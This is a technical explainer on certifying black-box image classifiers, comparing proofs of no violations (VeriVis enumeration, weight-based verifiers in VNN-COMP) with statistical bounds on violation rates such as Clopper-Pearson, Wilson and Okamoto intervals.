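# Statistical model checking of black-box image classifiers: what a bound on the violation rate can and cannot certify

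## Two kinds of safety claim about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Most are neural networks, which compute the label using many numerical weights fitted to example pictures. An inspector can learn little from those weights about how the program will treat a new picture. Statistical model checking offers a guarantee without inspecting the weights. The tester runs a system on randomly drawn inputs, counts how often it violates a stated requirement, and reports, with a stated confidence, whether the probability of a violation is below a limit.

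Take a classifier f and one photograph x₀, which f labels "stop sign". Cameras sit slightly crooked, so the label ought to survive a small rotation, say up to 5 degrees either way. Someone who has examined f might report one of two things:

- No rotation in this range changes the label.
- At most 0.1% of rotations drawn at random from this range change the label, with 95% confidence.

Write S for the set of images that these rotations of x₀ produce. The claim of no violations is then

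for all x in S: f(x) = f(x₀).

The rate claim needs a probability distribution D over S and a number θ:

Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x₀)] ≤ θ, where x is drawn from D and θ = 0.001.

The claim about the violation rate also comes with a guarantee that the procedure behind it reaches a wrong verdict with probability at most δ = 0.05. The claim of no violations has no counterpart to D, θ or δ. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, calling the two tasks "qualitative" and "quantitative" verification.

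The distribution determines how much each rotation contributes to the violation rate. Suppose that f changes its label only when the picture is rotated clockwise by more than 4.9 degrees. If the tester draws angles uniformly from −5 to 5 degrees, the label changes in 1% of draws, ten times the permitted rate. If the tester considers small rotations more likely and uses a probability density that falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 5 degrees on either side, the label changes in only 0.02% of draws, and the rate claim is true. The claim of no violations is false in both cases because the classifier is the same.

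The *threshold* θ is the largest violation rate that the requirement tolerates. Someone has to choose it, since sampling cannot determine it. The *error budget* δ limits how often the testing procedure may accept a classifier whose violation rate exceeds θ. If δ = 0.05, this may happen in at most 5% of repetitions. Such errors are possible because random draws can miss the bad angles. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in their paper on *ProCerDCL*, a tool that checks whether compiling a neural network for faster execution changes its labels. If the true violation rate is 1%, 100 independent draws contain no failure with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

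The 95% confidence guarantee is frequentist, as Li and colleagues point out about their own bounds. It limits how often the procedure errs over repeated samples, but it does not give a 95% probability that this particular classifier meets the threshold. To assign a probability to a single verdict, the tester would also need a prior view of how common good classifiers are.

Proving that there are no violations also settles the rate claim for every distribution on S, since the rate is then zero. But a bound on the rate does not prove that there are no violations. Over a continuous range of angles, even a rate of exactly zero is not enough, because a single bad angle has probability zero under a smooth distribution. The rate claim is attractive because a tester can establish it. Baluta and colleagues complain that the verifiers that prove the absence of violations need the network's internals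 and often time out or give no answer on large networks. VeriVis, a tool that checks every distinct image a rotation can produce, however, does not need the internals.

### What the tester sees and counts

A customer of a commercial vision service usually has *black-box access*, meaning it can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or code. A *property* is a requirement on the classifier's output for an input, here that f(x) equals f(x₀). A *violation* is an input on which the property fails, and the *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a tested input is a violation. The *violation rate* p is the probability that an input drawn from D is a violation.

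The oracle for rotations is easy to run because it only compares two labels and needs no human judge. It checks only whether the labels match, so if f labels the stop sign a balloon at every angle, the violation rate is zero. The oracle of Li and colleagues has the same limit, since it detects that a compiled model and its original disagree but not which of them is right. Checking a property such as "every image gets its correct label" requires the correct labels, which usually have to come from a person.

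Both claims about the stop sign are *local claims*, which concern altered versions of one image. A *global claim* concerns a whole population of images, such as all those taken by a delivery fleet's cameras in a year. Pham, Li and Sun (2020) give a formula for robustness at each level in *SOCRATES*, a platform that combines several methods of analysing neural networks. Local robustness requires every image within a distance c of x₀ to have the same label as x₀, while global robustness requires any two images within c of each other to have the same label.

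A classifier that satisfied the global formula for every possible array of pixels would have to give all pictures the same label, because small steps lead from any picture to any other. Any useful classifier therefore violates the formula somewhere, so the only sensible question is how often. At the local level, by contrast, a tester can reasonably hope for no violations.

### From random runs to single queries

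Statistical model checking was used on other systems before it was applied to neural networks. Ordinary model checking explores every state that a model of a system can reach and tests the model against a formula. The number of states can exceed any computer's memory, and some random systems have no practical exact method. In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed sampling the system's behavior instead, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Younes's slides of the same title give the example of a cluster of workstations whose parts fail and are repaired at random times. The requirement is that the probability of the quality of service dropping below a minimum within 50 time units is at most 0.1.

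The procedure of Younes and Simmons needs only sample runs of the system. A simulator runs the cluster from its starting state. A checker then compares the run with a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, and records a 1 if the formula holds and a 0 if it does not. After every run, a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald checks whether there is enough evidence to decide if the formula holds with the required probability. The user sets separate limits beforehand on the chance of rejecting a requirement that the system meets and the chance of accepting one that it fails. Telling a rate just above the threshold from one just below it would take an enormous sample, so the user also specifies an *indifference region*, a band of rates around the threshold in which the test may give either answer.

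Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, fixed the number of runs in advance. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, they take

N = 4 ln(2/δ) / ε²

runs. With their settings, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that comes to about 950,000. The size of the system does not appear in the formula. On the "dining philosophers", a textbook puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources, the exact model checker PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, while the sampling tool handled 100 on the same machine in a little over two hours. The same independence from size makes the method attractive for neural networks. A network with a hundred million weights costs more per query than a small one, but it needs no more queries.

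Little of this machinery is needed when the system is a classifier. A classifier takes one input and returns one output, so a run is a single query. Nothing happens in sequence, so the formula needs no temporal logic and only compares labels. The result is a string of ones and zeros. If the draws are independent and the oracle's answer for an input never depends on earlier queries, each entry is a 1 with the same unknown probability p, and the number of ones follows a binomial distribution. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) describes probability estimation in statistical model checking generally as "estimating binomial proportions", a problem that statisticians have studied for about a century.

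An accuracy of 99.9% on a test set is an estimate, and the reader has to guess how far to trust it. Statistical model checking uses a rule, fixed beforehand, that turns the count into a verdict and limits the chance that the verdict is wrong. Li and colleagues accept when an upper confidence bound on p, computed for instance with the Clopper-Pearson formula, is at most θ. They reject when a lower bound exceeds θ plus a margin, and otherwise return no verdict.

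Baluta and colleagues' tool may return either "yes" or "no" when the violation rate p lies between the threshold θ and θ plus the margin, and neither counts as an error. With a threshold of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05%, a "yes" therefore lets a reader of the certificate rule out only rates above 0.15%. Li and colleagues count either answer as an error when the rate is between 0.1% and 0.15%.

Moving to classifiers also changes where the randomness comes from. In the workstation cluster, components fail at random, and Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain in their survey, *Statistical Model Checking*, that the simulator draws runs from the distribution the system defines. If a classifier always gives the same picture the same label, all the randomness comes from D, which the tester chooses, so p depends on both the classifier and D.

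The older literature also uses "black box" in a different sense. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, mean a deployed system that analysts can watch but not control. Legay and Delahaye call a system "white-box" if the tester can generate as many runs as desired, so a vision service with secret weights would count as white-box for them. Younes, in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, observes that a tester who can generate runs on demand has full control over the probability of a wrong result, whereas a tester with a fixed batch of recordings can only work out afterwards how strong the evidence is. A tester who can query a vision service can get labels on demand, but may still have only a fixed batch of realistic photographs to submit.

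### The argument for accepting a rate

The case for relying on a low violation rate is practical, and nobody in this literature claims that a low rate implies the absence of violations. Baluta and colleagues hold that for many applications it is enough to know that the chance of failure is controllably small. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to base regulation on that idea. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs, a statistical tool would compute an upper bound on the failure rate without access to the model's internals, and the result would serve as a certificate with legal consequences. This reasoning needs five premises.

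1. The bound is statistically *sound*: the procedure errs no more often than it states, whatever the true violation rate.
2. The bound stays sound if testing stops early.
3. The samples represent use, meaning that D matches the *operating distribution*, the distribution of inputs that the classifier meets in use.
4. Nobody searches for the remaining violations.
5. The certified rate is low enough for the system that relies on the classifier.

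Therefore, anyone who would buy, license or deploy the classifier based on a claim of no violations may do so based on the weaker rate claim instead.

Mathematics can settle premises 1 and 2, but tools do not always follow the mathematics. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checkers use approximations that produce wrong results more often than the tools' stated confidence allows. RoMA, the tool that Levy and Perl recommend, fits a normal curve to the confidence scores that the network gives to wrong labels instead of counting violations. Levy and Perl concede that these scores are not always normally distributed.

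Premise 2 matters because queries cost money and testers like to stop when the results look good. If a tester recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every query and stops at the first favourable one, each check adds another chance of a false acceptance. A sound procedure has to correct for these repeated checks.

Premises 3 to 5 concern the world around the classifier, so drawing more samples from the same D cannot show whether they hold. Younes gives an example that applies to premise 3. A system must reach a certain state within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9, but the true probability is 0.63. All the recordings end before time 50. In 39 of the 100 recordings the system has already reached the state, and the other 61 are undecided. An analyst who discards the undecided recordings sees 39 successes in 39 cases and accepts the requirement with a p-value of 0.016, which looks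 like good evidence. A team makes the same mistake if it drops blurred photographs from its test set because nobody can label them.

Premise 4 excludes *adversarial inputs*, which someone finds by searching for a violation, usually by altering a normal image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Pham and colleagues tested whether a property of a small network for aircraft collision avoidance held with probability at least 95%. The property passed the statistical test after 300 random inputs, but an optimisation routine then found a violation in under a second. Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attackers from their certificate, arguing that aviation standards also treat failures as random events rather than attacks.

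Aviation also shows how demanding premise 5 can be. Levy and Perl cite aviation's limit for safety-critical functions such as flight control, which is a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. A classifier that handles ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so a violation rate of 0.1% permits an average of 36 violations an hour. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong label.

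## Claims of no violations: checking every case

Rotating a photograph of a stop sign by every angle up to 5 degrees produces only finitely many distinct pictures, because a digital picture is a grid of whole-number pixel values at whole-number coordinates. A rotation by 1.00001 degrees, for example, usually produces exactly the same picture as a rotation by 1 degree. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in a tool called VeriVis, which lists every distinct picture that a transformation can make from one photograph, sends each to the classifier and compares the labels. If no label changes, the tester has proved the local claim with queries alone; otherwise, the tester has a violation to show the developer.

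### From infinitely many angles to a finite list

In the simplest case, brightness, VeriVis adds a constant to every pixel value. The values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 12.3 has the same effect as adding 12.4. VeriVis therefore needs to test only the 511 whole numbers from −255 to 255, however large the picture is. Pei and colleagues call such numbers *critical parameter values*. Any parameter between two neighbouring critical values produces the same picture as one of them.

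Rotation takes some geometry. Put the origin at the centre of the picture. Rotating by an angle c carries the pixel at (i, j) to

(i cos c − j sin c, i sin c + j cos c),

and VeriVis rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number. The pixel travels along a circle, but its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns.

Rotating a picture of 3 × 3 pixels by an angle c moves the pixel at (1, 0) to (cos c, sin c). At 30 degrees sin c reaches 0.5, and the pixel jumps to (1, 1). At 60 degrees cos c falls to 0.5, and the pixel jumps to (0, 1). The corner pixel at (1, 1) is further from the centre and jumps sooner, at 24.3 degrees, then again at 65.7 degrees. By symmetry the other six outer pixels jump at these same four angles, and the centre pixel never moves. A quarter turn therefore produces at most five different pictures, so five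 queries determine the label for every angle in it.

The same reasoning gives the length of the list for a real photograph. A rotation through a small angle Δ, in radians, carries the pixel at (i, j) about Δ|j| sideways and Δ|i| up or down, so the pixel crosses about Δ(|i| + |j|) halfway lines. In a square picture w pixels wide, |i| and |j| each average w/4, and the w² pixels together make about Δw³/2 crossings. Pixels that lie a quarter turn apart cross at the same angles, which divides the count by four:

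number of critical angles ≈ Δw³/8.

For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Δ is 0.0698, which gives an estimate of about 98,000 critical angles for a picture 224 pixels wide. Pei and colleagues' table lists 95,496 for that width and 225,552 for a width of 299. Their introduction gives 95,496 for the larger picture, but the estimate for that width is about 233,000, so the table must be right.

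They also bound how fast each list grows with the number of pixels n. In the table below, O(1) means the length does not depend on n, and O(n²) means it grows at most in proportion to n².

| Transformation | Growth | Range tested | Critical values at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | O(1) | three flips | 3 |
| Brightness | O(1) | −100 to 100 levels | 200 |
| Contrast | O(1) | gain of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
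| Average smoothing | O(n) | windows of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 |
| Translation | O(n) | up to 10 pixels | 400 |
| Covering part of the picture | O(n) | every position of one mask | 33,856 |
| Rotation | O(n²) | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 |
| Scaling | O(n²) | factor of 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 |
| Shear | O(n³) | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 |

Median smoothing, erosion and dilation, the other three transformations in the study, behave like average smoothing. Shear is the worst case because its horizontal and vertical parameters can take any combination of values. The bound is loose for rotation. The estimate above grows as w³, or n^1.5, and the counts for the two widths fit that rate.

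### What the tests found in 2017

Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on fifteen systems: six networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), four networks that steer a car, and the commercial vision services of Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They checked up to twelve properties per system, one for each transformation, with ten photographs per property. For the classifiers, a violation was any altered photograph whose top label differed from the original's.

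Every system had violations. Among the ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 changed its label on an average of 45,643 of the 225,552 rotations within 2 degrees, about one in five, and VGG-16 did so on 9% of its rotations. Pei and colleagues tested the services on only seven properties with few cases to check, because queries were slow and cost money. Google's service changed its top label at an average of 82 of the 200 brightness settings, and Clarifai's did so at 25.

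Ten photographs are too few to rank the services, and overlapping labels can inflate the number of violations. Google's service tagged one photograph "spider", "arachnid" and "invertebrate". If a brighter copy had moved "arachnid" to the top, the oracle would have recorded a violation even though both tags were right. The results also describe the services as they were in 2017.

Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the brightness settings that changed the label. A tester therefore cannot check only the brightest and darkest versions and assume that no setting in between changes the label.

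The abstract states that VeriVis verified "around 31.7%" of the test images on average. That number matches the mean of four results for a single network, MobileNet, on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The four properties needed only three or four queries per photograph. MobileNet kept its label throughout on 28.5% of the photographs under median smoothing, 34.6% under erosion, 31.0% under dilation and 32.8% under reflection. Its ordinary accuracy on the same photographs was 70.7%. Reflection is a harsh test, since two of the three flips turn the picture upside down, but the claim of no violations was also false for most photographs under each of the other three properties. No verification method could have established the claim for those photographs.

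### The price of a complete check

Pei and colleagues did not test rotation on the commercial services, but the cost can be estimated from their figures. They paid $0.001 per query and waited 0.905 seconds for each answer from Google. Checking all rotations within 2 degrees for one photograph takes 95,496 queries, which would cost about $95 and, if sent one at a time, take about 24 hours. Checking the stop sign's range of 5 degrees either way would take about 240,000 queries, which would cost about $240 and take about 60 hours at the same rate.

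The check is much faster with a copy of the network. Pei and colleagues needed 12 minutes per photograph on a laptop to check rotations within 2 degrees for VGG-19, a network that can process many pictures at once.

Bounding the violation rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 queries if none of them fails. Checking all 95,496 pictures takes about thirty times as many queries, but it finds even a single violation, which a random sample of 3,000 would most likely miss.

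### Where the list stops being short

A complete check covers one photograph and one family of transformations. Checking a hundred photographs takes a hundred times as much work and still does not support a global claim. The result also assumes that the service always gives the same file the same label, and it no longer holds if the provider changes the model.

The number of distinct pictures also depends on how the software rotates the image. VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest grid position, but photo software often uses bilinear interpolation, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones. The weights vary continuously with the angle, but the averages are rounded to whole numbers, so the number of distinct pictures is still finite. A new one appears whenever any pixel's average crosses a rounding boundary. If a grey picture is 224 pixels wide and its brightness changes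 by ten levels, on average, from one pixel to the next, its pixels travel about 300,000 pixel widths in total over the 4-degree range, so their values change about 3 million times. This makes the list of pictures about thirty times longer, and the tester has to compute it afresh for every photograph because the angles at which the picture changes depend on its content. The shorter check doesn't cover the interpolated pictures, because they are different inputs. Tilting the camera produces different inputs again, because the camera records the scene anew.

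Resizing by the service does not invalidate the check. The service's answer depends only on the uploaded file, so trying every file also accounts for any resizing that follows. But the list of files must match the size of the upload. If the customer's camera sends pictures 3,000 pixels wide, the formula gives about 236 million critical angles, and testing them all would cost $236,000 per photograph. Shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels before rotating it gives a shorter list, but those pictures differ from the ones the service produces when it shrinks the camera's files. Many of the 236 million files probably look identical once the service has shrunk them, but a tester with black-box access cannot tell which.

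Combining transformations multiplies the number of pictures to check. Rotations within 2 degrees combined with 200 brightness settings produce 19 million pictures from one photograph, and querying them all would cost $19,000 and take 200 days. Pei and colleagues pair every critical value of one transformation with every critical value of the other, which covers software that rounds after each step. Many programs instead merge a rotation and a shift into one movement and round once. The critical angles then depend on the shift, so the paired list can miss pictures.

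Enumeration is infeasible when each pixel may vary independently. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value may rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, there are up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pictures, a number with almost 72,000 digits. A rotation has only one parameter, so the rotated pictures lie along a single path through the space of possible pictures. Independent changes instead fill a box with 150,528 dimensions, and barely visible adversarial inputs usually lie in such a box.

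### Proof from the weights

A verifier with access to the network's weights can check a whole set of pictures without testing each one. Suppose each pixel may vary within a small interval. The first layer multiplies the pixels by known weights and adds them up, so the verifier can compute the lowest and highest possible values of each sum. It carries these intervals through the remaining layers to get an interval for each label's score. If the interval for "stop sign" lies entirely above those for all other labels, no picture within the pixel intervals changes the label.

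The intervals are often too wide to rule out a violation. If two neurons output the same value x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half and bounding each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. The leading verifiers combine tighter bounds with branch and bound, a systematic search through such splits.

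All of this requires access to the network's structure and weights (white-box access). A tester who can only send queries learns the classifier's answers only for the images sent. Other classifiers give the same answers for those images but a different answer for some image between them, and the tester cannot tell which classifier they are querying. A service provider could run a verifier on its own model, but its customers would have to trust the result.

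In 2017, Pei and colleagues wrote that Reluplex, a well-known verifier, had handled only networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons. Verifiers have since begun competing in a yearly contest, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers gave seven tools the same problems and a time limit for each. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on the problems closest to image classification.

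| Networks | Weights per network | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-sized network, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Two mid-sized networks, 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 94 | 5 | 1 |
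| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |

Network size alone is no longer the obstacle that Baluta and colleagues complained of in 2020. The type of network and the size of the permitted change now matter at least as much. The vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, have only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%. Each pixel could change by only one level in 255, yet 75 of the 200 problems were still unsolved after 100 seconds each. The VGG-16 set has just 18 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

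The people who proposed the problems had filtered them, so these counts are not success rates for ordinary photographs. For the two mid-sized sets and the transformers, they dropped the problems that were easiest to prove. For the transformers, they also dropped pictures on which an attack had already found a violation.

The camera problems come closest to the tilted stop sign, but they allow rotations of only about 0.00025 degrees. VeriVis covered a range 8,000 times wider. The rotations are this small because the contest records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the rotation, and the verifier must check every picture within those limits. If the range were wide, rotation would produce almost none of these pictures. The traffic-sign set used nine photographs and five sizes of pixel change, and α,β-CROWN found a violation in every problem it solved.

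Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two such networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels. The first labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to two levels in 255 per pixel. The second is wider and labels 85.4% correctly, but only 60.3% could be certified, and 14% of its problems ran past a limit of 1,000 seconds. When each pixel may change by up to eight levels, networks trained for that range label only about 57% of pictures correctly, and only about 35% are certified.

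### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

A verifier's claim of no violations allows for no chance of error, but verifiers do make mistakes. The 2025 contest included a set of 50 problems, and the designers had hidden a violation in each one. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the set, found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly declared 12 of the properties proved, and CORA did so for 18. Statistical model checking limits the chance of a false acceptance in advance, but for a verifier with a bug that chance is unknown. Kaulen and colleagues say that requiring tools to supply a proof with each verdict is a long-term goal.

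One contestant, SobolBox, does not use the network's weights. It samples inputs, continues searching from those with the most extreme outputs, and reports "verified" if the observed range of outputs contains no violation. On 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers, it reported 795 as verified. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080, proving 433 and reporting violations in the rest, so at least 362 of SobolBox's "verified" verdicts conflict with a violation that α,β-CROWN reported. SobolBox's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The failures are evidence against treating a search that found no violation as a proof, but not against a properly computed bound, because SobolBox states no violation rate and no δ.

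Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that runs. Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in standard double precision, rounding down, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 from left to right but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

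Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already warned that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier the team tested gave wrong results on these networks. The attack requires tampering with the weights. Without tampering, rounding should matter only where two labels have almost the same score.

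Such near-ties do occur. Kaulen and colleagues found violations that appeared on one machine but not on another. This decided the ranking on the set with 100 labels. NNV, a tool that can fall back on a method with only probabilistic guarantees, came first with 190 of 200 properties "verified" when the organisers required each reported violation to reappear exactly. When they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, 19 of those verdicts turned out to be wrong and NNV came last. The 2026 contest fixed the software version and tightened the rules, but Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule can settle the borderline cases for every computer.

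VeriVis queries the running network, so its results aren't affected by differences between that network and its mathematical description. But it queries the network only once per picture. If a service spreads its requests over different machines, a picture whose top two labels have nearly equal scores may get "stop sign" during the check and another label the next day.

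## Bounding a violation rate from a fixed number of tests

If 2,995 random rotations of the stop sign all leave the label unchanged, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1%. Clopper and Pearson published this calculation in 1934. It requires the tester to fix the number of draws n in advance, make the draws independently from the distribution D, and count the violations k.

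### Inverting the binomial test

If the violation rate is p, the probability of seeing k or fewer violations in n draws is

F(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n draws are violations. When k is less than n, F falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, since a high violation rate makes a low count unlikely. F therefore equals the error budget δ at exactly one rate, which is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound p_U. The tester rules out any higher rate because it would produce k or fewer violations with probability below δ.

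To prove that this bound is sound, suppose the true rate is p. The bound is wrong if it lies below p, which happens only when the count k is so low that F(k; n, p) is less than δ. If there is no such count, the bound is never wrong. Otherwise, let k* be the highest such count. The bound is then wrong exactly when the count is k* or lower, and the probability of this is F(k*; n, p), which is less than δ by the choice of k*. The argument works for every value of p, as premise 1 requires.

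Software computes p_U from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. To see the connection, imagine n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and count each one below p as a violation. There are k or fewer violations exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so

p_U = B(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k),

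where B(q; a, b) is the value that a beta variable with parameters a and b stays below with probability q.

If there are no violations, F is simply (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound becomes

p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Setting this equal to the threshold θ and solving for n gives the number of clean draws that the tester needs:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − θ), rounded up.

At 95% confidence, ln δ is −2.996, and for small θ the denominator is close to −θ, so the bound is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the "rule of three" and use it to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. The table gives the number of draws needed at this confidence level.

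| Threshold θ | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| One in a million | about 3.00 million | about 4.74 million | about 6.30 million |

Lowering the threshold θ increases the number of draws needed far more than raising the confidence does. Going from θ = 1% to 0.1% multiplies the draws by ten, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence at θ = 0.1% increases them only from 2,995 to 4,603. At the price and speed that Pei and colleagues recorded for Google's service in 2017, a bound of one in a million would cost about $3,000 and take a month of queries sent one at a time. Bounds far below one in a million need other methods.

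One violation in 2,995 draws raises the bound to 0.158%, which exceeds the 0.1% threshold, so the classifier does not pass. If the tester then continued to 4,742 draws and accepted the classifier if there was no second violation, a classifier with a rate just above 0.1% would have two chances to pass. Its total probability of passing would be 7.6%, more than the 5% allowed. The test with 4,742 draws is valid only if the tester chose that number at the start.

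The reason to choose the longer test, which allows one violation, is that a good classifier is more likely to pass it. A classifier with a true violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 draws without a violation and a 92% chance of getting through 4,742 draws with at most one. A sound bound limits the buyer's risk of accepting a bad classifier, but it doesn't limit how often a good one fails the test.

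Testers can slightly misjudge the confidence of a bound taken from software, because many packages return a two-sided interval, which splits δ equally between the two ends. With no violations, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3.69/n, as Agresti and Coull (1998) note in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*. A tester who relies on that figure needs 3,688 clean draws for a bound of 0.1%, and has 97.5% confidence in that bound, rather than 95%.

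### What $3 buys

The complete check of one photograph for rotations within 2 degrees needed 95,496 queries, which cost about $95 and took about a day. If the tester instead picks 2,995 of those rotated pictures at random, the queries cost $3 and take 45 minutes at the prices and speeds that Pei and colleagues give. If no label changes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 95 of the 95,496 pictures are violations.

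This count depends on every picture being equally likely to be drawn. If the tester draws angles uniformly instead, a picture that appears over a wide range of angles comes up more often than one that appears over a narrow range. The bound then limits the share of angles that change the label, but more than 95 pictures could be bad.

The saving grows with the size of the list, because the formula does not depend on that size. The photograph 3,000 pixels wide has 236 million distinct rotations, and the sample still costs $3, but a rate of 0.1% now allows 236,000 bad pictures.

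A poor classifier needs even fewer tests. VGG-16 changed its label on an average of 9% of rotations. For a photograph with that violation rate, the first violation would appear after about eleven draws on average. If the plan allows no violations, the tester can stop there, since further draws could not change the verdict.

In *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, Mu and Lim (2024) applied the same binomial calculation to CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained with seven different methods. They estimated the share of pictures for which fewer than 1 in 10,000 slightly altered copies changes the label. Establishing this for one picture at 95% confidence takes 29,956 randomly drawn copies with no label change. By their estimate, the share was at least 84.2% with ordinary training and at least 90.6% with a method that trains for a low violation rate.

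Two features of the procedure weaken these figures. Mu and Lim enlarge each sample until the test gives a verdict, but the fixed-sample formula does not account for checking the results repeatedly. They also treat the share of tested pictures that pass as the exact share in the whole population, so their lower limit allows for errors on individual pictures but not for the choice of pictures.

### Coverage and the cheaper intervals

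Other formulas for the same problem are simpler or give narrower intervals. The usual basis for comparing formulas is *coverage*, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated experiments. For given n and p, coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains p. A sound method has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every p.

The textbook formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ = k/n and adds a margin on either side:

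p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no violations the margin is zero, so a single clean draw "proves" a violation rate of exactly 0. Larger samples do not reliably cure the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% at 591 draws and drops to 79.2% at 592.

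The drop occurs because a sample with exactly one violation gives an upper limit of about 2.96/n, which is just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 draws and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples at this rate have exactly one violation, and their intervals contain the true rate at 591 draws but miss it at 592.

The Wilson interval computes the margin from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It keeps a sensible width when the tests find no violations, and its coverage stays near 95% for most rates. Agresti and Coull show that coverage can fall to 83.8% for rates close to zero, however large the sample. This happens because, at a true rate of about 0.18/n, roughly 16% of samples contain a violation, and the lower limit then lies above the true rate. This error could lead a tester to reject a good classifier, but not to accept a bad one. The one-sided Wilson upper bound, however,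 can also fall below the true rate more often than its nominal level allows, which could lead a tester to accept a bad classifier.

The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, is sound but wasteful. It guarantees a margin of ε on either side of the observed rate after

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

draws, an eighth of the number that the formula of Hérault and colleagues requires. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate 18,445 draws by Okamoto and at most 9,701 by Clopper-Pearson. The second figure is for the worst case, an observed rate of one half, at which Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *What Are the Odds?* that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest. If 9,701 draws produce no violations, the upper end of the interval is only 0.04%.

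The Okamoto margin is the same for every violation count, so it does not shrink when the count is near zero. Bounding the violation rate by θ with a one-sided bound takes ln(1/δ)/(2θ²) draws with no violations, a number that grows with the square of 1/θ. The table compares the methods' one-sided bounds for a threshold of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The last column gives the probability that a classifier with a violation rate just above 0.1% passes.

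| Method | Clean draws needed | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | 99.9% |
| Wilson | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| Okamoto | about 1.5 million | practically 0% |

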